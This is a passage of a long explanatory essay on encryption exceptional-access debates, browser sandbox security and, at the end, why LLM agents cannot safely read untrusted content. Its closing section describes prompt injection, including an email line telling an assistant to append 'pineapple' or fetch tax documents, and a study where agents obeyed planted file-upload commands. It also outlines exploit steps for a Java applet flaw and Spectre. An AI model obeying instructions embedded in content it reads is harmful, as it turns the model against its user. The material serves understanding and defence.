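The government then turned to escrow in software, with private companies holding the keys, and made exporting easier for firms that promised to build it in. In May 1997 eleven experts, including Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Bruce Schneier, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They set aside the details of particular designs and looked at what governments wanted from all of them. Governments wanted access to every kind of encrypted data, without the user's knowledge, at any hour and, under US rules, within two hours.

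These requirements remove the safeguards that a company has when it keeps spare keys to its own archive. The company can lock the keys in a bank's safe deposit box, and the few employees who may use them probably know one another, so it has a good chance of noticing misuse. A system that must secretly supply keys to thousands of police officers within two hours has to keep those keys connected to a network, and the person whose messages are read, who has the most reason to look for misuse, never learns that anyone used the key. Businesses also don't need spare keys to conversations, because two phones that lose the key to a call can agree on a new one.

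The experts called a secure system on this scale "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". They did not call it impossible, and they left others to decide whether the benefits justified the cost. Critics replied that companies were already developing key-recovery products. In an updated edition, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) answered that those products met only the easier requirement, letting the right people get the keys, and had not been shown to keep everyone else out.

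One mass-market product did give a government special access. In 1996 the American company Lotus wanted to export its Notes email software with 64-bit keys, but export rules allowed only 40. In the version for foreign customers, Lotus encrypted 24 bits of every key so that the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to search for only the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to search for all 64, which would take about 17 million times as long. In 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* revealed that Swedish officials and members of parliament used this version, and they were unhappy to learn how it worked.

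The US government gave up on key escrow in 2000, as the experts had advised. Writing again in 2015 with four others, they attributed this largely to pressure from industry during the dotcom boom and resistance from some American allies, though they thought their own report had also helped.

In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years it would be able to understand at most 40% of its wiretaps, and possibly none. That did not happen, even though the government never got the access to encrypted messages it wanted.

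### "Keys Under Doormats"

The dispute returned after Apple began encrypting iPhones by default in 2014 and messaging apps adopted end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. James Comey, then director of the FBI, and David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, wanted companies to keep a way for police to read the data. Fifteen experts, including all eleven who wrote the 1997 report, responded with a new assessment, *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Their argument has four premises.

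Exceptional access conflicts with *forward secrecy*. In an app with forward secrecy, the two phones agree on a new key for each exchange and delete it afterwards, so a thief who breaks in later can't read messages recorded earlier. The obvious way to add escrow is to attach to each message a copy of its key, encrypted so that the escrow agent can open it. Anyone who steals the agent's key can then read every message that used it. The agent could change its key often and destroy the old ones, but to let the police read messages from the past year, it would have to keep the keys for that year, and those messages would remain at risk.

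In many modern systems, the same temporary key hides a message and proves that nobody has altered it, so a police force with that key could also forge messages from the suspect. Designers could avoid this by using separate keys, but that would roughly double the computation and create more chances to make a mistake.

Access also makes software more complex, and complex software has more bugs. Cryptographers have missed serious flaws even in short, published designs, including one in a well-known 1978 protocol that went unnoticed for 17 years. An access feature would be harder to test than most, because police would use it secretly, and hundreds of thousands of developers would each have to add it to their own apps. Deliberate weaknesses can also outlive the policy behind them. In the 1990s, export rules led developers to include weak encryption in web software. Some of it was still there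 in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

The keys would be a concentrated target. Engineers normally protect a very valuable key by keeping it offline or splitting it between several people, but the police want access too quickly for that. Abelson and colleagues give examples from telephone networks, which the law already required to support wiretaps. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, someone used the wiretapping software in a Vodafone Greece switch to listen to about 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister. Vodafone hadn't bought the wiretapping feature, which came with an upgrade, and lacked the auditing tools that might have revealed its use. At Telecom Italia, insiders apparently enabled the wiretapping of about 6,000 people over a decade. When the NSA tested switches built to comply with wiretapping laws, it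 found security problems in every one.

The last premise concerns *jurisdiction*. If Alice in one country writes to Bob in another, both governments may want a key. German companies may not want an American agency to have their keys, and few Western governments would be happy to give China one. Criminals could use apps from a country that requires no access, unless governments block or ban those apps.

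The risk of a stolen key grows with the number of governments that hold one. Suppose that 50 governments each have a key that opens everyone's messages, and that each key has a 1% chance per year of being stolen, independently of the others. The chance that at least one key is stolen in a given year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

### Proof and judgement

Some of this argument is a matter of logic. If a stored key can open last year's messages, whoever steals that key can open them too. If the same key both encrypts and authenticates messages, anyone who has it can forge them. No invention will change this, although a designer can limit how many messages each key opens. But the authors wrote only that "all known methods" of escrow conflict with forward secrecy, which leaves some room for a new method that doesn't.

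The rest is a judgement based on experience, since nobody has proved that a government or company can't guard a key well enough. Apple and Microsoft already guard keys that would let a thief send malicious updates to huge numbers of devices, and they have kept selling software. But the record of such keys is mixed. Abelson and colleagues mention that the makers of the Stuxnet malware used signing keys belonging to legitimate companies, and that in 2011 thieves took the secret data behind RSA's login tokens. A company also signs updates fairly rarely, under its own procedures, whereas an access key would have to serve many police forces every day.

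### The case for access

Supporters of exceptional access point out that police with a warrant can enter a house or open a parcel, and they don't see why a phone or a chat should be different. Cameron said Britain should not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even with a warrant signed personally by the home secretary. Comey said the FBI wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules, and that building access in from the start would be safer than improvising it afterwards. Child-protection groups add that many investigations begin when a company finds images of abuse on its own service, which it can't do if it can't see them.

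Supporters of access accept that some risk would remain, as society does when it gives the police power to break down doors. Abelson and colleagues said that they did not object to lawful surveillance. They were concerned about scale, since a corrupt officer with a battering ram can enter only one house at a time. They compared the proposal to a rule that air traffic controllers must be able to fly any airliner from the ground. This would be useful in a hijacking, but it is so risky that few people take the idea seriously.

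It is hard to tell how many investigations encryption stops. The FBI said for months that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in one year. In May 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that a counting error had inflated the total and that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

That February, the US National Academies had published *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*, which proposed eight questions for judging any plan, including how reliably it would give investigators what they need, how it would affect security and human rights, who would pay, and what other countries would do. The committee took no side on whether to require access. Several engineers had presented possible designs to the committee, and some newspaper coverage suggested that experts were close to a solution. Susan Landau, a committee member who had co-written "Keys Under Doormats", replied that these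 were only sketches and that the committee had not found any of them secure.

### Designs for locked phones

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft who had earlier created Lotus Notes, proposed one of these designs. It deals only with phones that the police have physically seized:

1. The phone stores its passcode encrypted with a public key belonging to the manufacturer.
2. An officer with a warrant makes the phone display the encrypted passcode and sends it to the manufacturer.
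3. The manufacturer decrypts it with a private key kept in a vault and sends back the passcode.
4. When the officer unlocks the phone this way, a chip permanently freezes its contents. The police can't tamper with the evidence, and the owner can see what happened.

This plan is a much smaller target than Clipper, because a thief with the manufacturer's key still has to steal a phone before reading it. Steven Bellovin, Blaze, Dan Boneh, Landau and Ronald Rivest assessed the plan using the Academies' questions and objected that the vault would have to handle requests from many police forces, including foreign ones. The cryptographer Eran Tromer found a way to misuse the system without breaking into the vault. A thief copies the encrypted passcode from a stolen phone's screen to a second phone and lets the police seize the second one. The police obtain the passcode and type it in, and the second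 phone sends it to the thief by radio. The cryptographer Matthew Green doubted that a chip could reliably freeze the phone, because companies were already selling police a device that bypassed the protections in Apple's chips.

Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, tried to design a system without a master key. In his design, the phone stores a copy of its passcode in a special part of its hardware. To retrieve the passcode, someone has to hold the phone for a set time, perhaps 72 hours, and then enter a code from the manufacturer that works only on that phone. Thieves couldn't do this remotely or quickly, and they would have to repeat the process for every phone.

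This plan largely answers the worry about a single key that opens everything, but it leaves the problems of authorisation. Three years earlier, Abelson and colleagues had asked how a manufacturer could check the credentials of thousands of police agencies and confirm that each lawfully possessed the phone. A government that detains a journalist at the border can easily keep the journalist's phone for three days. Hardware is also expensive to repair if a flaw turns up after millions of people have bought it. These are good reasons for caution, but they are weaker than the case against a universal key. Nobody has tested Savage's design on a phone on sale to the public, and it would not help investigators who want to read messages as a suspect sends them.

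### A silent participant

In November 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, proposed a way to give police access to encrypted messages. An app like WhatsApp encrypts a group message so that each member's phone can open it, and the company's servers send the phones the list of members. Levy and Robinson suggested that the company could secretly add the police to a suspect's chat as one more member. The encryption would not change, and the company wouldn't need a master key. They compared the method to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone wires, and thought it no more intrusive.

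They also expected the details of any such scheme to become public, and did not think all criminals would switch to another app as a result, according to Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

Forty-seven companies, campaign groups and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, rejected the idea of secretly adding the government to encrypted chats in an open letter in 2019. Apps normally notify members when someone joins a chat, and many let users compare codes to check that no stranger holds a key. To keep the addition secret, the company would have to give every user software that can hide a member of a chat. A hacker or a dishonest employee who gained control of the company's servers could use the same feature. Levy replied that the proposal was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion.

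The silent participant avoids the objection about forward secrecy, because the police receive only messages sent after they join. But it depends on users being unable to check the company's list of keys, and checking has become easier. In 2023 WhatsApp introduced a public record of its users' keys that outsiders can audit, and Apple added a similar check to iMessage. Companies that wanted to add silent participants would now have to weaken those protections too.

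### Scanning on the device

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse without looking at people's other photos. Before uploading a photo to Apple's iCloud storage, an iPhone would use a function called NeuralHash to calculate its fingerprint, which stays the same even if someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. The phone would compare the fingerprint with an encrypted list from child-protection organisations. The system would hide the result of each individual comparison from both the phone and Apple. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple could decrypt low-resolution copies of the matching photos, and its staff would check them before reporting the account.

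Apple cautiously assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly match one innocent photo in a million. Someone with 100,000 photos would then probably have no false matches, and would practically never have 30. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

But this calculation covers only accidental matches. Within two weeks, a developer had extracted NeuralHash from existing iPhone software and published it. Hours later, Cory Cornelius, a researcher at Intel, used it to produce a collision, a picture of grey noise with the same fingerprint as a photo of a dog. An attacker might send someone innocent-looking pictures whose fingerprints are on the list. Apple said that the final version would differ and that a second, secret function on its servers would catch such fakes. Its staff would probably also notice that the pictures were harmless. No similar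 safeguard would catch an abuser who altered an illegal image just enough to change its fingerprint. Researchers in Darmstadt later showed that this worked on NeuralHash with changes that people could barely see.

Fourteen experts published *Bugs in our Pockets* that October. Most had worked on "Keys Under Doormats", but Vanessa Teague, who had found flaws in Swiss and Australian voting systems, was new to the group. Their main objections were that scanning would search everybody's device without suspicion, and that nothing in the technology restricts it to child abuse material. Users can't read the encrypted list of fingerprints, so they couldn't tell if a government had forced someone to add one for a protest leaflet. Apple had promised to refuse such demands and to use only fingerprints supplied by organisations in at least two countries, but these were policy commitments that a government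 could pass a law to override.

Levy and Robinson disagreed again in 2022, arguing that companies could scan devices safely in many situations. Apple, which had postponed its plan in September 2021, dropped it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning everyone's private photos would give data thieves new ways in and could lead to demands for wider surveillance. Apple had come to agree with its critics after designing what was probably the most careful system of this kind. On the day it dropped the plan, it announced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most of what people store in iCloud.

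### Salt Typhoon

New evidence for the premise about concentrated targets emerged in the autumn of 2024. Hackers working for the Chinese government, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large US telephone companies. A 1994 law requires these companies to be able to carry out wiretaps. In November the FBI and CISA, the US cyber-security agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that US investigators had requested under court orders.

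A foreign spy agency could use such information to find out which of its agents the FBI was watching. Something similar happened to Google, where Chinese hackers got into a database of surveillance targets, as Abelson and colleagues note.

The public evidence does not show that Salt Typhoon got in through the wiretapping systems or used them to listen to calls. Ordinary phone calls and text messages are not end-to-end encrypted, so intruders with enough control of a carrier's network can intercept them without using those systems. The case therefore shows that spies will go after records of lawful surveillance and that large companies can fail to protect them, but not how secure a separate, carefully guarded store of keys would be. The FBI had complained about end-to-end encrypted messaging for a decade, but CISA responded to the intrusions by advising senior officials and politicians to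 use no other kind.

### Britain's orders to Apple

In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read iCloud data, including data under Advanced Data Protection. The order applied to iCloud customers worldwide, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple responded that February by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection from Britain. Apple keeps the encryption keys for ordinary iCloud accounts in its data centres and can give investigators the data, so Martin suggests that the withdrawal may have been enough to comply.

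American politicians were furious that the order applied worldwide, and Britain reportedly dropped it. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain then issued a second order, limited to British users, which Apple is also contesting. The retreat fits the warning about jurisdiction. Britain could not demand access to Americans' data without a quarrel with the United States, and an order that covers only British users misses much of what a foreign suspect stores.

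On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple such an order, which ministers had refused to do for almost two years. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the order is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped the police for years and that the order "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". But Apple has no such ability for data under Advanced Data Protection. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) points out that Apple would have to redesign the feature so that the company held the keys. Apple says that it has never built a master key and never will.

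New users in Britain still can't switch the feature on, and Apple has told existing users that they will have to switch it off. Apple has kept its promise not to build a master key, but its British customers have lost their protection against anyone who breaks into Apple's data centres.

### The EU's scanning law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that could have forced messaging services to scan even encrypted chats. Opponents call it Chat Control. Scanning end-to-end encrypted messages would in practice have meant scanning them on users' devices, as Apple had planned to do with photos.

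In November 2025 the EU Council, which represents the member states, dropped the proposal's duty to scan all private messages. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes critics who feared that the new text would still push companies to scan "voluntarily". In July 2026 the EU adopted a temporary law that lets companies scan unencrypted messages until April 2028. End-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal are exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

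Negotiators have provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted messages out of the permanent law too. They still disagree about unencrypted messages, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable cited in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). At least nine countries want to let companies search everyone's messages for known images, new images and attempts to groom children. The European Parliament wants searches only for known images, aimed at particular users and approved in advance. France's representative described leaving out encrypted messages as a concession to the Parliament.

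The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, says that matching known images works well and respects privacy. It warned this week that children are at risk until the EU reaches a deal (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to a post by a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, but as of 2 December they had not agreed on important points (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). For now, the experts' advice has prevailed on encrypted messages. The remaining dispute is mostly about privacy, because scanning unencrypted messages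 doesn't require weakening encryption.

### How investigators managed without it

None of today's major end-to-end encrypted messaging apps has openly added exceptional access. So far, then, the experts' advice has been followed, but their prediction remains largely untested because no such system has faced attackers. The nearest examples are the telephone wiretaps, which involved calls without end-to-end encryption, and the export version of Lotus Notes, which gave the NSA only part of each key.

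Investigators have found other sources of evidence. Encryption hides what a message contains but usually not who sent it, when or from where. Many people back up their phones to ordinary iCloud accounts, whose keys Apple holds. Police also buy tools that exploit flaws in phones. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock the iPhone of a gunman who had helped kill 14 people in San Bernardino, California, then dropped the case when an outside company found a way in.

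Hacking can also work on a large scale. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug dealers. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 6,500 arrests over the next three years. Several experts who wrote "Keys Under Doormats" prefer this approach because it uses existing flaws and doesn't require companies to add new ones. But police who want to keep using a flaw have a reason not to report it, and criminals may find it too. Hacking is also slow and expensive, which police forces consider a serious drawback but many privacy advocates welcome as a limit on surveillance.

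The FBI ran an encrypted messaging service with exceptional access built in. From 2018 to 2021 it secretly controlled ANOM, which sold about 12,000 phones to criminals in more than 100 countries. The app attached a master key to every message, much as Clipper attached its access field, and the messages led to more than 800 arrests. Clipper's potential customers knew about the access field and mostly stayed away, but ANOM's customers recommended the phones to one another without knowing about the master key.

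## Running code from strangers in a web browser

Companies mostly followed the experts' advice on encrypted messages, but browser makers did not follow it on programs that run inside web pages. In 1996 three researchers published an alarming assessment of such programs. Over the next three decades, billions of people came to run programs of this kind, nearly all written by strangers, every day.

The programs in the 1996 study were Java applets. Sun Microsystems released the Java language in 1995, and Netscape built it into Navigator, then the leading browser. When someone opened a page with an applet, the browser downloaded the applet and immediately ran it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what even a hostile program can reach. Navigator's rules barred applets from the user's files and let them connect only to the server they had come from.

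### Flaws in Java

Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, described several ways out of the sandbox. One of them got round the rule about connections. Before an applet could connect to a server, the browser looked up the numerical addresses of that server and of the one the applet had come from. If the two sets of addresses overlapped, it allowed the connection. An attacker could exploit this in four steps:

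1. The applet requests a connection to a made-up name in the attacker's own domain.
2. The browser looks up that name on a server that the attacker runs.
3. The attacker's server returns two addresses, one for the machine the applet came from and one for a mail server inside the victim's company.
4. The sets overlap, so the browser lets the applet connect to the company's mail server.

The company's firewall didn't help, because the applet was already running on an employee's computer. Sun and Netscape patched this hole, but another attack reopened it.

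That attack exploited a difference between Java and bytecode, the lower-level code that browsers receive. Java's rules stopped an applet from creating a class loader, the component that determines which code a name refers to. But the browser's check on incoming bytecode didn't enforce this rule, so an attacker could get around it by writing bytecode directly. With its own class loader, an applet could make two parts of a program treat the same object as different types, and so access data that Java marked as private, including the data Java's security manager used to determine what an applet was allowed to do. The team found this just before the paper's submission deadline and didn't have time to explore all its consequences.

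Dean and colleagues concluded that Java "in its current form cannot easily be made secure". They thought it needed a significant redesign and expected people to keep finding flaws. But they guessed that competing systems would have done no better under the same scrutiny, and they wrote of remote code in general that "more work is required to make it safe". They were judging one system as it stood in 1996, and they assumed that someone could eventually make code from strangers safe.

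The same researchers then helped with the work, and by the end of the year Wallach and Felten had a scheme for granting applets limited privileges. Netscape planned to include it in Navigator 4.0. Under this scheme, according to *Politeness Pays as Secure Java Asks for Privileges* (1996), a game could save its high scores on the user's disk but couldn't read a bank statement there. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's warned that any powerful language for web programs raised the same concerns as Java, but called the potential of distributing software this way "practically limitless".

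Microsoft came closer to a general condemnation in 2000. The first of its "Ten Immutable Laws of Security" held that if a bad guy can persuade you to run his program on your computer, it isn't your computer any more. The essay advised people never to run a program from an untrusted source. Taken literally, this advice rules out most of the modern web, but it fits ordinary programs, which have all the powers of the person who runs them, much better than sandboxed ones.

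### ActiveX and consent

Microsoft released ActiveX controls, a rival to applets, in 1996. An ActiveX control was an ordinary Windows program that a web page could install, and it ran without a sandbox. Its publisher signed it with a digital certificate, and Internet Explorer showed the publisher's name and asked the user whether to install it.

A signature shows who published a program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program is harmless. Fred McLain, a programmer, showed this in 1996 with a properly signed control called Exploder, which shut down the visitor's computer. The following year the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, demonstrated a control that slipped a money transfer into the victim's Quicken accounting software. The publisher's name could also be false, as it was in 2001, when the certificate company VeriSign issued two certificates in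 Microsoft's name to an impostor.

A signature can help investigators find a culprit if the victim notices the damage and can trace it to the control. It helps much less beforehand, when the user has to judge a stranger's program by its publisher's name. Dean and colleagues had already criticised permission requests in HotJava, Sun's browser. They expected many people to switch the protection off if an applet made repeated requests, and others to stop reading the requests and click "Okay" every time.

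### Why JavaScript survived

The prediction about Java was right. In January 2013 the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers because criminals were exploiting another flaw. Weeks later Facebook and Apple disclosed that hackers had used Java to break into employees' computers. Chrome dropped the interface that Java applets depended on in 2015, and Oracle, which had bought Sun, removed applet support from Java in 2018. Microsoft left ActiveX out of its Edge browser in 2015 and retired Internet Explorer in 2022, though some companies still run old ActiveX controls in a compatibility mode.

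JavaScript, a separate language from Java despite its name, also appeared in Navigator in 1995. Nearly every website now uses it. Like an applet, it is code from strangers, and researchers have found many flaws in the software that runs it.

Part of the difference is that browser makers write that software themselves, so they can repair it and confine it. Java and ActiveX came as plug-ins, separate programs attached to the browser. When Google designed Chrome, it left plug-ins outside the sandbox by default because existing ones were written to run with the user's full privileges. An attacker who found a flaw in a plug-in could therefore use it to install malware. Plug-ins also disappeared because the iPhone never ran Java applets and JavaScript gradually became able to do most of what people had wanted them for.

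### Limiting what a script can reach

JavaScript's main restriction is the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a protocol (such as HTTPS), a host name and a port number. A script can read data only from the origin of the page it runs in. If someone has a bank's page open in one tab and a malicious page in another, the malicious page's scripts can't read the bank balance.

Scripts also have few ways to reach the rest of the computer. A script on an ordinary web page can't open a file by name. If a site wants a photo, the browser shows a list of the user's files, and the script receives only the one the user picks. Dean and colleagues had proposed this kind of dialog for applets. It also relies on the user's consent, but choosing a file is easier than judging whether a publisher is honest.

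All these rules fail if an attacker finds a suitable bug in the browser. Charlie Reis, an engineer on Chrome, said in a 2019 lecture, *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre*, that the browser had more than five million lines of C++. That is more than 500 times the length of seL4, the kernel with a safety proof. When Google launched Chrome, its developers wrote in the Chromium Blog post *A new approach to browser security* (2008) that "code perfection is something almost impossible to achieve" for a project that large.

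Chrome's designers assumed that attackers would break into part of it. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes an attacker who knows an unpatched flaw that lets them run any code in the browser. The attacker also has a website, which costs about $5 to set up, and can attract visitors. In an earlier study, about $50 of advertising brought in a quarter of a million people. The design aims to stop this attacker from installing lasting malware, recording what the user types into other programs, or stealing files.

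Chrome divides the browser into two parts. The rendering engine runs websites' scripts, decodes their images and works out what each page should look like, all inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces. The browser kernel runs outside the sandbox and manages files, passwords and the network. It treats the rendering engine as a black box that takes in web pages and produces pictures of them.

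Even the icon that a site displays in its tab follows this route. The kernel downloads the icon but doesn't decode it, because a malicious image could exploit a bug in the decoder. It passes the file to a rendering engine, which returns a grid of pixels for the kernel to copy to the screen. If the icon does exploit a bug, the attacker gains control only of the sandboxed rendering engine.

Barth and colleagues tested the idea on flaws that researchers had disclosed in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari over the previous year. Of the 54 flaws that let attackers run code of their choice, 38, or about 70%, would have been inside Chrome's sandbox. This estimate comes from people who worked on Chrome and counts flaws rather than attacks, but it also shows that they expected the sandbox to miss the other 16.

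Chrome protected the user's computer from malicious websites, but its designers had deliberately left a large gap in how it protected websites from one another. The kernel relied on the rendering engine to enforce the same-origin policy, so an attacker who took over the engine could read the user's cookies for every site and use them to get into the user's accounts. Closing the gap immediately would have broken many existing sites, and few people would have used a browser that couldn't display them.

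### Spectre

Google was already working on this gap when researchers disclosed Spectre in January 2018. Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain. A script can use them to read memory that it has no right to see:

1. The script reads from a list many times, always at a valid position, so the processor comes to predict that the next position will be valid too.
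2. The script then requests a position beyond the end of the list. Before the check on the position finishes, the processor fetches whatever byte is stored there. Suppose it is part of a password and has the value 83.
3. Still running ahead of the check, the processor uses that value to pick an entry in a second list, and copies entry 83 into its fast memory.
4. The check fails and the processor discards its results, but entry 83 stays in the fast memory.
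5. The script times how long it takes to read each entry in the second list. Entry 83 is the quickest, so the secret byte was 83.

Browser makers had assumed that a script couldn't read another site's data in the same process unless the browser had a bug. Spectre let scripts do this "even without bugs in Chrome", according to Chromium's *Site Isolation* documentation.

Browser makers first responded by making clocks less precise, so that scripts couldn't measure such small differences. Dean and colleagues had suggested investigating "fuzzy time" for applets 22 years earlier, and noted that nobody seemed to have analysed timing leaks in Java. But imprecise clocks make the attack harder without preventing it. The Hacker News (2021), a security news site, called the early patches a "band-aid" and quoted Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze, who argued that only separate operating-system processes could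 provide the protection needed.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome did this. Each rendering process now holds pages from only one site, and the browser kernel blocks its access to other sites' cookies. Spectre still works inside a process, but the data it can reach belongs mostly to the attacker's own site. The change also closes much of the gap that Barth and colleagues left, because an attacker who takes over a rendering process no longer gets access to all of the user's accounts.

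Google turned on site isolation for desktop users in 2018, which increased memory use by roughly 10%. On Android, where memory is scarcer, Google enabled it in 2019 only for sites that users log in to, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. Firefox began its rollout in 2021. Many people therefore browsed for three years with protection that the browser makers considered inadequate.

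### Updates and bounties

Containment gives browser makers time to fix a flaw, but the fix has to reach users. Reis, Barth and Pizano observed in *Browser Security* that many people kept running old versions after a patch was available. Chrome has downloaded updates silently since 2008 and installs them when it restarts.

Chrome's code is public, so attackers can study a fix and work out the flaw before most users have the new version. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) puts the time needed to assess and fix a flaw, then test and release the update, at one or two days, and some users then put off restarting. Google is trying out two security releases a week and developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs.

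Browser makers also pay outsiders to report flaws. In 1995 Netscape offered rewards for bugs in the version of Navigator that introduced applets. AI has recently disrupted these reward programs. By March 2026 Google had already received more reports that year than in all of 2025, and in May it cut its payments. In October it raised them, quadrupling the basic reward for memory-corruption bugs to $2,000 and offering up to $20,000 for the most serious ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). That month it also paid a record $250,000 to the security company XBOW, whose researchers had used an OpenAI model to build a complete attack on Chrome in six days (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*).

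Google also uses AI to search its own code. Two consecutive releases in 2026 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. One bug that AI found was over 13 years old and would have let a compromised rendering process trick the rest of the browser into reading the user's files, which the 2008 design was meant to prevent. Google argues that each repair leaves attackers with less to use. That is true, but the total also shows how many security bugs users had been exposed to.

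### The remaining risk

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Google's annual review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts 90 of them across all kinds of software in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10%, or at most eight, which the review describes as a historical low. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that the protections are working, but add that attackers have become better at hiding, so some attacks may have gone unseen.

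The browser sandbox escapes discovered in 2025 support the more hopeful reading. Charrier and colleagues found that none of them relied on a general flaw in the sandbox itself. Each went through a particular operating system or piece of hardware, such as the software for one maker's graphics chips, so it works on fewer devices.

The low may not last. In November 2026 Google patched the eighth Chrome zero-day of the year, according to *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026). That equals the highest possible 2025 total for all browsers combined, although the two counts may use different rules. Google fixed the flaw within four days of receiving a report. The flaw was in the code that handles XML, a data format, and the 2008 design had placed that code in the rendering engine. According to Google's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-125350*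 (2026), attackers could run code "inside the sandbox". They would have needed another flaw to reach the user's files.

Attackers can use one flaw against many people, so these figures don't measure how many people were harmed. Still, a handful of known zero-days a year is few for software that billions of people use to run strangers' code all day. The public has accepted the remaining risk, mostly without knowing it.

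### Enforcing a boundary without judging the code

Containment works because a browser can enforce a boundary without determining what the code is meant to do. When a process requests a bank's cookies, the browser checks which site the process belongs to and refuses if it is not the bank's, whether the process is running a harmless chess game or a thief's script. Neither program can change which site it came from. Designers of AI agents would like an equally simple boundary on what an agent may do after reading a stranger's text.

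Browser makers also have an advantage over film studios, because the device's owner wants the protection to work. A customer who breaks a film's copy protection gets a free film, whereas someone who disables the browser's sandbox only puts their own files at risk.

The same-origin policy applies regardless of a script's intent, so it can't prevent harm done within its rules. A fake bank page can collect a password without breaking any rule, because the user types it in. A browser also gives every script in a page the same access, whoever wrote it, so the policy would not have stopped the attack on iVote in New South Wales, which came through a tracking script included in the voting page.

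## Why experts say LLM agents cannot safely read untrusted content

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools it can use to act, such as email, a browser or a command line. Designers of these agents have no boundary as reliable as the one browsers enforce between websites. Many security experts say nobody knows how to build an agent that can safely read untrusted content, meaning text or images that may come from an attacker.

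### One stream of text

Suppose Maya asks her agent to summarise her unread email. The agent works in a loop:

1. Ordinary software puts together one long text. It contains the developer's instructions, a description of the tools and Maya's request.
2. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts one new token after another. Here the new tokens spell out a request to fetch the unread email.
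3. The software fetches the emails and adds them to the end of the same text.
4. The model continues from the whole text, emails included. It may produce the summary or ask for another tool, in which case the loop repeats.

In one of the emails, a tennis club says that Saturday's lunch has moved to noon and, in the last line, asks any assistant reading it to end the summary with "pineapple". If the summary ends that way, the club has carried out a harmless prompt injection, but a malicious sender could use the same method to ask for Maya's tax documents.

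The software does label the parts, using markers called role tags to show where the developer's instructions, the user's words and the output of tools begin and end. Developers train models to take orders from the user and to treat tool output, such as Maya's emails, only as information. An outsider usually can't forge the tags, because the provider's software breaks up any that appear in other people's text. But the tags are part of the same stream, and the model has to learn what they mean from examples.

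In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models learn to identify the source of a text by its role tag. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which tag a passage was in. Since the words were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside the tag for tool output. If the models went by the tag, the classifier should have rated these messages as tool output. Instead, across four models, it gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that they came from the user.

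The models had apparently learned to recognise users by how they write. Ye and colleagues compare this to guessing a stranger's job from their clothes and speech without checking their ID. It usually works, but an attacker can imitate a user's style. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in which a web page contained a command to upload a private file, and they varied the text around the command. The agent obeyed 2% of the commands that the classifier rated least like a user's and 70% of those it rated most like a user's. The four models were modest in size, and larger ones may keep track of sources better.

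According to Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, MIT Technology Review reported in July 2026 that researchers had argued at a leading AI conference that LLMs can never be fully secure. The description fits the paper by Ye and colleagues, which identifies a cause of the vulnerability but doesn't prove that claim. One of its open questions is how a different design or training could help models identify more reliably who is speaking.

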